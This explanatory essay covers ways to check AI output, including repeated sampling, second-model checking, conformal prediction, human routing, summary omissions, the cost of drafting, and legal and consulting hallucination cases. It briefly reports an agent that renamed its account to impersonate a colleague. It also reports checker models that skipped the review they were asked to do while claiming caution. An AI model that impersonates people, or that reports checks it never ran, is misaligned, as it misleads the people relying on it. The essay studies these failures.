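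Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A simple program that compared the recipient with the intended name would have caught this, but only if someone had thought to write it.

### Asking the same model many times

Where no test or database exists, a developer can ask the model the same question many times and treat any disagreement among its answers as a warning. This method misses errors that the model repeats every time.

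Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took wrong answers to trivia and science questions and asked the model each question 15 more times. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 15 new answers meant the same as the original. They tested *semantic entropy*, a method that groups answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. Its AUROC across four models was between 0.82 and 0.92 when the wrong answers varied between attempts, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse.

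That failure follows almost from the definition, because a method that looks for disagreement can't detect an error when every answer agrees. It can even do worse than chance, since correct answers sometimes vary. More importantly, errors that varied became much rarer on the science questions as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Suppose the hospital's model makes 400 errors in 10,000 summaries, and 300 of them vary between attempts while the other 100 don't. Repeated sampling can expose at most the 300 that vary, or 75%. If a larger model makes only 100 errors that vary but still makes the 100 that don't, it makes half as many errors even without a check, but sampling can expose at most half of them. Tan and colleagues tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters, all now old, so the trend may not continue in the newest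 models.

### Asking a second model

A different model might not repeat the first one's mistakes. Many UK business leaders already use one AI to check another, according to a survey reported in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026). In the same survey, 56% said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading.

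Findings seem to conflict on how much a second model helps. Tan and colleagues found that when Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But Shi and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between those of a model and a panel of people.

The results differ partly because the teams counted different things. Tan and colleagues counted only shared errors with the same answer. Shi and colleagues counted every question that both models got wrong, and many of their tasks had only two possible answers, so two wrong answers had to match. On a trivia question, two models can both be wrong but name different people, and the disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. A second model is therefore probably more useful for checking a name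 or a figure than for checking a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a plan is safe.

The size of the overlap matters a great deal when errors are rare. If two checkers are each wrong in a share *e* of cases and their errors have an overlap of *φ*, then

share of the first one's errors that the second also makes = *e* + *φ* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the hospital's model gets the dose wrong in 4% of 10,000 summaries, and a second checker, also wrong 4% of the time, works out each dose separately. Staff look up the right dose whenever the two disagree. In the worst case, where both always make the same mistake when both are wrong, the results are as follows:

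| Second checker | Overlap | Disagreements to look up | Errors left, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 768 | 16 |
| People, at the measured overlap | 0.41 | 453 | 173 |
| Another model, at the measured overlap | 0.60 | 307 | 246 |

A hospital that multiplied the two error rates would expect 16 errors to remain, but there could be 246 if the models tend to make the same errors. The models would also disagree less often, which staff could easily mistake for a sign that the summaries were good. The overlap in errors has been measured on difficult questions, not discharge summaries, so the hospital would have to measure it on its own summaries.

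Letting the models discuss their answers can make those answers worse. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu had models answer multiple-choice questions, showed them how others had answered, and let them revise. Asked why an ice cube melts in a hand, one model correctly answered that heat moves from the hand to the ice. When it learned that three others had chosen the reverse, it switched to their answer.

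A revision does harm exactly when the original answer was right, so to block only harmful revisions, a system would need to know which original answers were right. Models can only partly do this. On questions about common misconceptions, groups of models that started mostly right reached a correct consensus in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with at most 32% for groups that started mostly wrong. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 members made no difference, and groups of different models did worse than their best member.

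Hu used mostly small open models and showed them only the others' choices, without arguments or evidence. Real reviewers usually share reasons, which could help or mislead. As with a clinician and a model, checking is safer if each model answers before seeing the other's work, and safer still if the second has a source the first lacked.

### A guarantee with a condition

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's confidence scores to list every answer that can't be ruled out, instead of giving only one. The method has a guaranteed error rate, even if the scores are poorly calibrated. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed it in the late 1990s.

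Suppose the hospital takes 999 old records in which staff have verified the right dose, and notes the probability the model gave that dose in each. The 950th highest of these probabilities is 8%. For each new patient, the software lists every dose to which the model gives a probability of at least 8%. If the list contains only one dose, the summary goes ahead. If it contains 2.5 mg and 5 mg, a pharmacist checks the record.

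The list includes the right dose at least 95% of the time. If the new patient resembles the earlier ones, her record is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the order, so the chance that it falls in one of the last 50 is 5%. This argument holds even if the model is badly overconfident. But a model with poor discrimination will produce long lists, so the pharmacist will have to check most of the records anyway.

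The 5% is an average over all patients. Suppose 10% of patients had their dose changed during their stay, and the list leaves out the right dose for half of them but for nobody else. The overall error rate is 5%, as promised, but it is 50% for the patients whose dose changed. Some of their lists may contain only one dose, which is wrong and would go ahead without a check.

The guarantee also fails if new patients differ from those in the 999 records. If the hospital opens a kidney ward and the share of patients with a changed dose rises to 30%, the error rate rises to 15% with the same model and threshold. The hospital could set a separate threshold for patients whose dose has changed, but it would have to know in advance which groups matter and verify enough records for each. A new version of the model would also need a new threshold.

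Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied the method to longer texts in 2024. Their software deletes the least certain statements from a model's answer until everything left is correct with a chosen probability. It reached probabilities of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the text. A lawyer could use it to get a memo with visible gaps, but 10% to 20% of such memos could still contain an error.

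### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Most of these methods end by passing some cases to a person. Whether this helps depends on which cases they pass on and who receives them. For every 1,000 of Shi and colleagues' questions, panels working alone would have corrected 127 of Sonnet's errors but replaced 155 of its right answers with wrong ones. A rule for choosing which answers to use, called a *router*, improves on Sonnet alone only if it accepts more of the 127 corrections than of the 155 new errors.

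Shi and colleagues tested routers that chose between a model's answers and people's. Some routers chose the more confident source, some turned to people when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and others used both confidences to predict which source would be right. Shi and colleagues picked the best router for each test setup after seeing the results, and these routers still averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better source alone. Because of that selection, the average overstates how well the method works. Routers based on the model's confidence also tend to leave its most confident mistakes uncorrected.

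A pharmacist who can phone the patient's doctor is in a better position than those panels. Suppose a router sends her 2,000 of the hospital's 10,000 summaries, and these 2,000 contain 240 of the 400 errors in the full set. If she gets 99% of those doses right, 20 errors remain in the cases she sees and 160 in the rest, for a total of 180. If she got only 88% right, as the model did on the same cases, the total would still be 400.

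### Checking food benefits

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a system that uses a language model and human reviewers to find caseworkers' mistakes in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food benefits program, before any money is paid. The model compares the documents in each file with what the caseworker entered and flags discrepancies, and an experienced reviewer examines each flag. From October 2027, states whose payment errors amount to 6% or more of SNAP benefits must pay part of the cost of those benefits.

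He assumed that the model flags 80% of the errors it could detect from the file, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. It can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, because the file contains no trace of it. Roughly, then,

share of errors corrected = share visible in the file × share flagged × share of those put right

If a state has an error rate of 10% and 80% of its errors are visible, the system corrects 51% of all errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and the rate falls to 4.9%. If only half are visible, it corrects 32%, and the rate falls to 6.8%. Even if the model flagged every visible error in that case, the rate would fall only to 6%, which still triggers the charge.

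The simulation used federal audit records from 2024, in which 26 states and the District of Columbia started at or above 6%. The table shows how many of these 27 fell below 6%. In the combined system, reviewers first check the flags and then search unflagged cases that a statistical model rates as likely to contain errors.

| Assumption | Flags alone | Flags plus a search of other cases |
|---|---|---|
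| Main assumptions | 19 | 26 |
| Model flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 |
| Model flags all visible errors | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct all flagged errors | 21 | 27 |
| Fewer kinds of error are visible | 14 | 25 |
| More kinds of error are visible | 27 | 27 |

With flags alone, better detection and better correction helped equally, as the formula predicts. In the combined system, poor correction did slightly more damage than poor detection. This is because an unflagged case can still get an ordinary search, but reviewers don't search a flagged case any further, even if they failed to correct the error.

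Searching the risky cases without flags brought 25 of the 27 below the threshold, but typically took about seven times as much staff time as the combined system. Chohlas-Wood didn't test a real model, so the savings depend on rates that nobody has yet measured. He also didn't estimate how often false flags would delay a family's food money.

The information available to the model made the biggest difference to flags alone. The most favorable assumption, under which all 27 fell below 6%, requires access to information that isn't in the applicant's file, such as wage records from employers. Similarly, the hospital might gain more by connecting its checker to the pharmacy's database than by buying a better model to reread the same forty pages.

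## When summaries can be relied on

People often regard summarizing as one of the safer jobs to give a language model. The facts are in the document, so the model doesn't have to recall them from its training, and a reader who doubts a statement can check it there. In the hypothetical hospital, a doctor who wonders about the 5 mg can open the record.

This argument applies only to what a summary contains, because the doctor has no statement to look up when the summary leaves something out.

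### Four kinds of error

Some errors in a summary take much more work to find than others, as these invented examples show:

| Error | In the record | In the summary | How a reader could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statement | No mention of penicillin | "Allergic to penicillin" | Search for "penicillin" |
| Altered fact | A doctor considered starting a statin | "Started a statin" | Open the passage about the statin |
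| Overgeneralization | No dizziness since Tuesday | "Does not get dizzy" | Open the passage and compare the wording |
| Omission | A stomach bleed last year | Nothing | Read the record |

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten kinds of error that an AI judge uses to grade summaries of financial texts. Five are altered facts, such as a swapped name or a dropped "not", three are inventions, and two are overgeneralizations. None covers facts left out entirely, because the judge looks for claims that the source doesn't support.

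Suppose the hospital's summary contains 25 statements, each linked to its source, and the doctor needs 20 seconds to check each one. She can check them all in a little over eight minutes. But to find out whether anything important is missing, she has to read the whole record, which takes forty minutes and leaves her with little need for the summary.

Readers miss many factual errors and omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tested AI judges on clinical notes, cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed text with planted errors and caught only about a quarter to a third of each type. So people may not check a statement even when it is easy to check. In another study the paper cites, clinicians who had the source beside them found 50.4% of omissions, though that figure is probably optimistic. Even the best AI judge set-ups found only 25% to 37% of omissions,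 no better than the physicians.

Software can narrow the search for omissions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. The program learned which sentences in a record clinicians tend to include, and it lists any that a new summary doesn't cover. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. But because the program learned from past summaries, it will probably miss whatever clinicians tended to leave out, so an empty list doesn't prove that a summary is complete.

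### Answers about the news

A BBC study published in February 2025 found significant errors in more than half of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news, as Stokel-Walker reports in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (2026). The assistants had altered or made up about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then extended the research to other countries. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was poor sourcing, which affected 31%. Major accuracy errors affected 20%, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC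 report*.

Gemini raised the average because 76% of its answers had significant problems. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, about 35% of the answers from the other three had significant problems.

These assistants had to find articles as well as summarize them, so the figures don't show how well a model summarizes a document it is given. But they weaken the argument that readers can trace each claim to its source. Almost a third of the answers had a serious sourcing problem, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. Readers won't notice this unless they check, and then they may have to find the real source themselves.

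In 2025, the share of answers to questions about BBC news that had a significant problem fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second, according to ASIS International. AI companies have since released several generations of models, so neither figure describes the answers a reader would get in December 2026.

### Notes of medical consultations

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested summaries of a supplied source in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write clinical notes from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. They tried 18 set-ups, varying things such as the instructions to the model, with 25 consultations in each. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

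| | Invented sentences | Omitted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Number in 450 notes | 191 | 1,712 |
| Share | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts |
| Serious (could change diagnosis or treatment) | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Serious errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasize that an invention was more likely to be serious than an omission. But omissions were so much more common that serious omissions outnumbered serious inventions by more than three to one. A note had about 29 sentences, so the 1.47% rate of invented sentences amounts to roughly two in every five notes.

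Some set-ups were much worse than others. In one, the model broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from those. The researchers hoped this would make the notes more precise, but it produced 54 of the 191 inventions. In another, better instructions cut serious omissions from 61 to none, though two serious inventions remained. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no serious omissions in 25 notes is still compatible with a rate of up to about 12%. The researchers also singled out this set-up as one of the two best after seeing the results.

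The researchers also had clinicians write notes from transcripts. The clinicians' notes contained slightly more invented content than the model's notes but fewer omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product writes such notes.

That version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models seem to invent less. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. Neither model invented or distorted anything in 75 tries, but Gemini had 68 omissions. It also supplied 51 points that the papers supported but the experts had left out of their answers.

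According to Lin and colleagues, evaluations now find that omissions are the most common failure in summaries of patient records. But *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports that a Japanese hospital that used AI to draft discharge summaries for rehabilitation patients found 19 inventions, ten of them serious, and only one omission. Published rates of invention in medical summaries range from 1.47%, reported by Asgari and colleagues, to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for such studies.

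### Summaries of research

A reader who opens every link can still miss an overgeneralization. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a result: extending a finding from the people studied to people in general, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

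In one trial, weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. A doctor who followed a link from that sentence would find the right drug, the right patients and a good result. She might well accept the claim, although the original conclusion covered only 26 weeks and did not mention safety.

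The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and of the models' summaries of them, contained a broad conclusion of this kind:

| | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

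Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained broad conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and a larger sample might well have confirmed it.

Experts who summarized medical articles for doctors did much better than the models, whose summaries of the same articles had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion.

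This measure is strict: it counts changing "was associated" to "is associated" as an overgeneralization, though that change would rarely hurt a patient. Some broad claims are also true, so the percentages are not rates of harmful error. The models were current in March 2025 and no longer are, but most of the newer ones in the study overgeneralized more than the older ones, so users can't assume that later models avoid the problem.

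### Newer models and supplied documents

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) includes a test in which models answer requests using a supplied document. AI judges pass an answer only if it addresses the request and the document supports every claim in it. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 74% of the time, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 62%. Gemini 3 Pro passed 69% of the time, although it was newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and much better at recalling facts without a document.

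An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported statement, so the pass rate can be low even when a high share of statements are correct. If each answer contains 20 statements, and each statement has a 1.5% chance of being unsupported, about 74% of answers will pass.

Automatic scoring adds some uncertainty. *FaithBench* (2025) compared detectors with human judgments on summaries that the detectors had disagreed about. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of only 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Changes in the tests also make trends hard to follow. Vectara, which ranks models by how faithfully they summarize articles, introduced a harder set of articles to challenge models such as GPT-5, so a model's error rate could rise even if the model had not changed.

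Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 all came out after Google DeepMind published those scores. They probably invent less, but Gemini 3 Pro's lower score is a reason to test them before relying on their summaries. A faithfulness test is also a poor measure of omissions, because a summary that leaves out the stomach bleed can pass if the document supports everything else in it. GPT-6.2 Astra's failures to mention missing files suggest that better models don't necessarily leave out less.

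### One summary, two uses

Suppose the hospital's summary of the 78-year-old's history lists every dose correctly but omits last year's stomach bleed. A social worker reads it before meeting with the patient, her daughter and a nurse to plan help at home. In two minutes, she learns that the patient lives alone, has weak kidneys and takes a blood thinner. At the meeting, the daughter mentions the bleed. If the daughter had forgotten, the group might have planned too few nursing visits, but could have added more later.

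On Tuesday a doctor uses the same summary to decide whether to add low-dose aspirin to the blood thinner. Some heart patients take both, but the combination makes bleeding more likely, and a recent stomach bleed is a strong reason to avoid it. Every statement in the summary is true, so checking the links wouldn't show her that it omits this patient's stomach bleed, and she might not find out until the patient bleeds again.

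The difference between the two uses can be written as

expected harm = chance of an omission × chance that nobody notices in time × harm if nobody does

Suppose 10% of summaries leave out something that matters to the decision. When a summary is used in a meeting, someone supplies the missing fact nine times out of ten, and otherwise the group has to meet again. When a summary is used to decide on a prescription, someone supplies the missing fact one time in ten, and otherwise the harm is 200 times as bad as an extra meeting. If an extra meeting counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm per summary is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01 for the meeting and 0.1 × 0.9 × 200 = 18 for the prescription. Relying on a summary for a prescription therefore does 1,800 times as much harm on average, even though the summaries are equally accurate.

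How much an altered fact matters also depends on how the summary is used. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* examined summaries of calls in which doctors arranged to transfer heart attack patients. Several times, the model recorded a drug as given when the doctor on the phone had only considered it or had it ready. A nurse could still use that summary to prepare a bed, but a cardiologist choosing the next drug might withhold one in the mistaken belief that the patient had already received it.

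The doctors who rated these summaries noted that some useful details were missing, but they often praised the model for leaving out unimportant parts of the calls. What counts as unimportant depends on the decision, so it may help to tell the model what the summary is for, although a colleague may later use it for something else.

### Conditions for relying on a summary

Readers can reasonably rely on a summary if they know the subject, each statement stays linked to its source, someone would notice any important omission before it did harm, and no irreversible decision depends on the summary alone.

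Links to sources let readers quickly find invented or altered facts in a summary, but only if the links remain when someone copies the text. Nobody who passed on Copilot's claim about a football match that never happened seems to have looked for a source.

A reader who knows the subject can notice problems that links don't reveal. A diabetes specialist would question the word "safe" after a 26-week trial, and a kidney specialist would notice a list of drugs with no kidney test beside it. People new to a subject save the most time by reading a summary but are the least likely to notice its problems.

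People are least likely to notice omissions when they use summaries to decide what not to read. Suppose a panel writing a treatment guideline has a model summarize 500 papers, then reads only the 50 that look relevant. If a summary exaggerates a paper's importance, the panel will find out when it reads the paper. But if a summary leaves out the one result that made a paper relevant, the panel won't read that paper and so won't discover the omission. The panel could read a random sample of the 450 rejected papers, but even if it read 60 and found none relevant, up to about 5% of the rejected papers, or 22, could still be relevant.

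The last condition still allows using a summary before an irreversible decision. The doctor considering aspirin can read the summary first, then search the record itself for bleeds, kidney tests and current drugs. That might take five minutes instead of forty. This works because she knows which facts could change her decision, so it is less suitable for an unfamiliar drug or a patient with an unexplained illness.

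A benefits office could let officials approve a claim from a summary but require them to read the whole file before refusing one. If a summary omits a payslip and the office approves the claim by mistake, it can usually recover the money. But an applicant could lose her home before she wins an appeal if the summary omits a letter proving that she qualifies.

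## When drafting with a model is reasonable

The same benefits office might have a model write its letters. Unlike a summary, a draft often has no source document to compare it with. Its facts may come from the official's request, the applicant's file or the model's training, and the finished letter doesn't show which. But an error in the draft can't harm the applicant until somebody sends the letter.

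### Uses that tolerate mistakes

In *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, written about a week after OpenAI released the chatbot, Narayanan and Kapoor (2022) used "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech meant to persuade without regard for the truth. They thought ChatGPT could still be extremely useful where the user can easily check the answer, as in finding a bug in a program, or where truth doesn't matter, as in fiction. They also included translation, because a model can learn what a correct translation looks like from the many web pages that exist in several languages. They advised against using ChatGPT to answer health questions, because users couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

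They also saw limits to these uses. Once a model points out a bug, a programmer can usually confirm it quickly, but checking a whole new program might take longer than writing it. In fiction, the models of 2022 could not process enough text at once to write a novel. They also sometimes produced racist or sexist passages, which are not made more acceptable by being fictional.

Better models have removed some of these limits. Current models can process a whole novel at once, and coding agents can test the programs they write. Errors are also much rarer in some kinds of draft. In an October 2026 experiment, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 one-page financial briefs with no wrong figures.

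Narayanan and Kapoor worried that readers could no longer take a well-written legal or technical text as a sign that its author knew the subject. Within days of ChatGPT's release, the programming site Stack Overflow had received thousands of wrong answers that read like correct ones, and experts had to read each one before the site could remove it. Polished writing is now an even weaker sign that anyone has checked the facts.

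### What a draft really costs

Whether a draft is "easy to check" depends on how long the check takes and what a missed error would cost. Using a model is worthwhile only if

writing time saved > checking time + expected cost of the extra errors that escape

Lijo (2026) works out the consequences of this in *Counting the Bandages*. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

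The break-even time for fixing a missed error is the number of minutes a model saves per draft, after checking, divided by the number of extra errors per draft. The formula counts only extra errors because people also make mistakes when they draft without a model. If a model saves 18 minutes per draft and three extra errors get through in every 100 drafts, the break-even time is 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes. The model is worth using if a missed error takes less than ten hours to fix.

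Drafting with a model sometimes saves time without lowering quality. In a 2023 experiment that Lijo cites, people who used ChatGPT for professional writing tasks finished in 40% less time and got grades 18% higher. In another experiment, consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without it, but only 60% of them reached the right answer, compared with 84.5%. The 11.5 minutes saved would make up for the extra errors only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right (11.5 / 0.245), and few clients could recover from bad business advice in that time. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

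The following examples use invented figures, in minutes:

| | Party invitation | Product description | Legal brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing time saved | 13 | 25 | 600 |
| Cost of an escaped error | 30 | 300 | 12,000 |
| Extra errors without a check | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| **Net saving without a check** | **11.5** | **−5** | **−1,800** |
| Checking time | 1 | 5 | 300 |
| Extra errors after the check | 2% | 1% | 1% |
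| **Net saving with a check** | **11.4** | **17** | **180** |

Checking the invitation makes almost no difference. If it gives the wrong date, a guest will probably ask, and the host will spend half an hour sending messages.

The product description is worth generating only if the shop checks it against the manufacturer's specifications. The figures are based on an error causing five hours of returns and complaints, which might be right for a lamp. But wrongly describing a snack bar as free of nuts could kill a customer, so the shop should copy the statement about nuts from the label.

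The lawyer spends ten minutes on each of the brief's 30 cited cases, reading enough to confirm that the case exists and supports her argument. This takes half the time the model saved, but she still gains three hours. If she skips the check, she will lose 30 hours on average. Four times out of five, though, nothing will go wrong and she will seem to have saved ten hours, so a few lucky briefs could easily persuade her that checking is a waste of time.

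Checking also limits how much a model can speed up work. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks in its GDPval test, which are based on real jobs, roughly 100 times faster than experts. In one set of these tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so even if its work never needed correction, an expert who reviewed all of it would be at most 3.6 times faster than one working alone (404 / 113.5).

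### How long to keep checking

Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes on average if there is one, that a found error takes ten minutes to fix, and that a missed one costs ten hours. In Lijo's model, the writer should stop when the chance that the draft still contains an error falls to

time to find an error / (cost if missed − cost if found) = 5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85%

At that point, one more minute of checking has about a 0.17% chance of finding the error. Finding it saves 590 minutes, so the extra minute saves, on average, about as much time as it takes.

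A writer who checks sensibly therefore leaves errors in the same share of drafts whether the model gets 2% or 20% of them wrong. A better model shortens the check but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the model's error rate drops below 0.85%, when she can stop checking. Making errors easier to find does improve the finished work. If links to sources cut the average search to one minute, she should keep checking until the chance of a remaining error falls to 0.17%.

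This holds only if she knows how often the model is wrong. If she thinks it is ten times as reliable as it is, and it is wrong in more than 8.5% of drafts, she saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are discovered. If she thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is, she loses only seven minutes, so it is better to underestimate a model's reliability than to overestimate it.

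Real searches are less regular than those in this model, and a real draft can contain several errors. Lijo tested part of the theory in an experiment that used copies of an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as reviewers. Each reviewer received a brief with nine figures from three companies' accounts. It could look up one line of the accounts at a time and needed nine lookups to check everything. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours lost, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty.

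Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts and told some reviewers the true rate and others that it was 3%:

| What the reviewer was told | Reviews with no lookup | Briefs that still had a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of drafts are faulty (true) | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 3% of drafts are faulty (false) | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |

The misinformed reviewers followed their instructions correctly, but from the false premise that the error rate was 3%. At that rate, skipping the check would lose 18 minutes on average, less than the 27 minutes needed to check everything. In practice, they saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and lost 135 minutes to missed errors. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, the model wrote that the figure was unverified and then looked up nothing.

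The experiment was small and tested one model on one task, so it can't show how people would behave. But it is direct evidence about a common arrangement in which one model checks another's drafts. When a reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it always corrected the brief, so the failures came from not looking up those lines. A company that tells its checking model that the drafts are nearly always right could be causing the model not to check them.

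Skipping the check can still be the right choice. Haiku wrote 140 briefs without an error, which puts its error rate below about 2.1% by the 3/*n* rule. That is under the 4.5% at which a full check saves as much time as it takes. But this justifies skipping the check only for briefs of that kind, and only where a missed error wastes ten hours.

### Once a court has the draft

In the summer of 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers produced supposed copies of the decisions, also written by ChatGPT. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented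 by AI, and a few in which the use of AI was only alleged.

The database had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

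He may be right about the trend, but the most recent quarters could also look low because some decisions take time to reach him. The total doesn't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain fabrications, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many false citations went unnoticed. Lawyers are a minority of those caught. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves, who are usually the least able to check a citation.

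The errors are also getting harder to catch with a database lookup. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

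Lawyers who use specialized research tools still need to read the cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in tools that search legal databases before they answer. Those rates are probably out of date, but lawyers who used such tools still appear in Charlotin's database.

In the legal brief example, confirming only that each case exists might take 30 minutes instead of 300. If that left an 8% chance of a false quotation or a misdescribed case, the net result would be 600 − 30 − 0.08 × 12,000 = −390 minutes, a loss of six and a half hours instead of a gain of three.

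The worst errors can involve facts rather than law. On September 9, 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a defense lawyer $5,000 and held him in contempt over his brief in a murder appeal. The brief contained testimony from witnesses who didn't exist, including a false description of the shooter's clothes. The lawyer had given ChatGPT a trial transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. If he had used the summary only to find passages in the transcript, he would have wasted some time looking for the false witnesses. Instead, he put them in a court filing for a man serving life in prison. A public defender has since taken over the appeal, which is still pending.

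The lawyer saves time by using a model, but much of the harm from its errors falls on other people. A New York judge, Linda Kevins, warned in January 2026 that invented citations waste the time and money of the court and the other side, and can harm the reputations of judges falsely named as having written the cited opinions (AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)). Under Lijo's formula, if the lawyer bears only a tenth of the ten hours lost to an error, the sensible stopping point for her alone rises from 0.85% to 5 / (60 − 10), or 10%. She would then let through almost 12 times as many errors while still acting in her own interests.

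Sanctions shift some of that cost back. In October 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case. Most penalties are much smaller. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among American entries that involved lawyers and a payment.

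### A report that people might act on

No opposing lawyer is paid to look for mistakes in a government report. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the system that penalizes unemployed people who miss their obligations. The report, which the department published in July 2025, cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment.

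Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, flagged the errors, Newsday (2025) reported. Emails released by the department (DEWR) show that it forwarded a journalist's questions to Deloitte and asked for an answer the same day. On October 3, a corrected version of the report appeared on the department's website. According to Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, this version left out more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, and Deloitte admitted using AI. Deloitte (2025) apologized to the department in a letter on October 14. It refunded just over A$97,000 (CFO Dive), about 22% of the original price.

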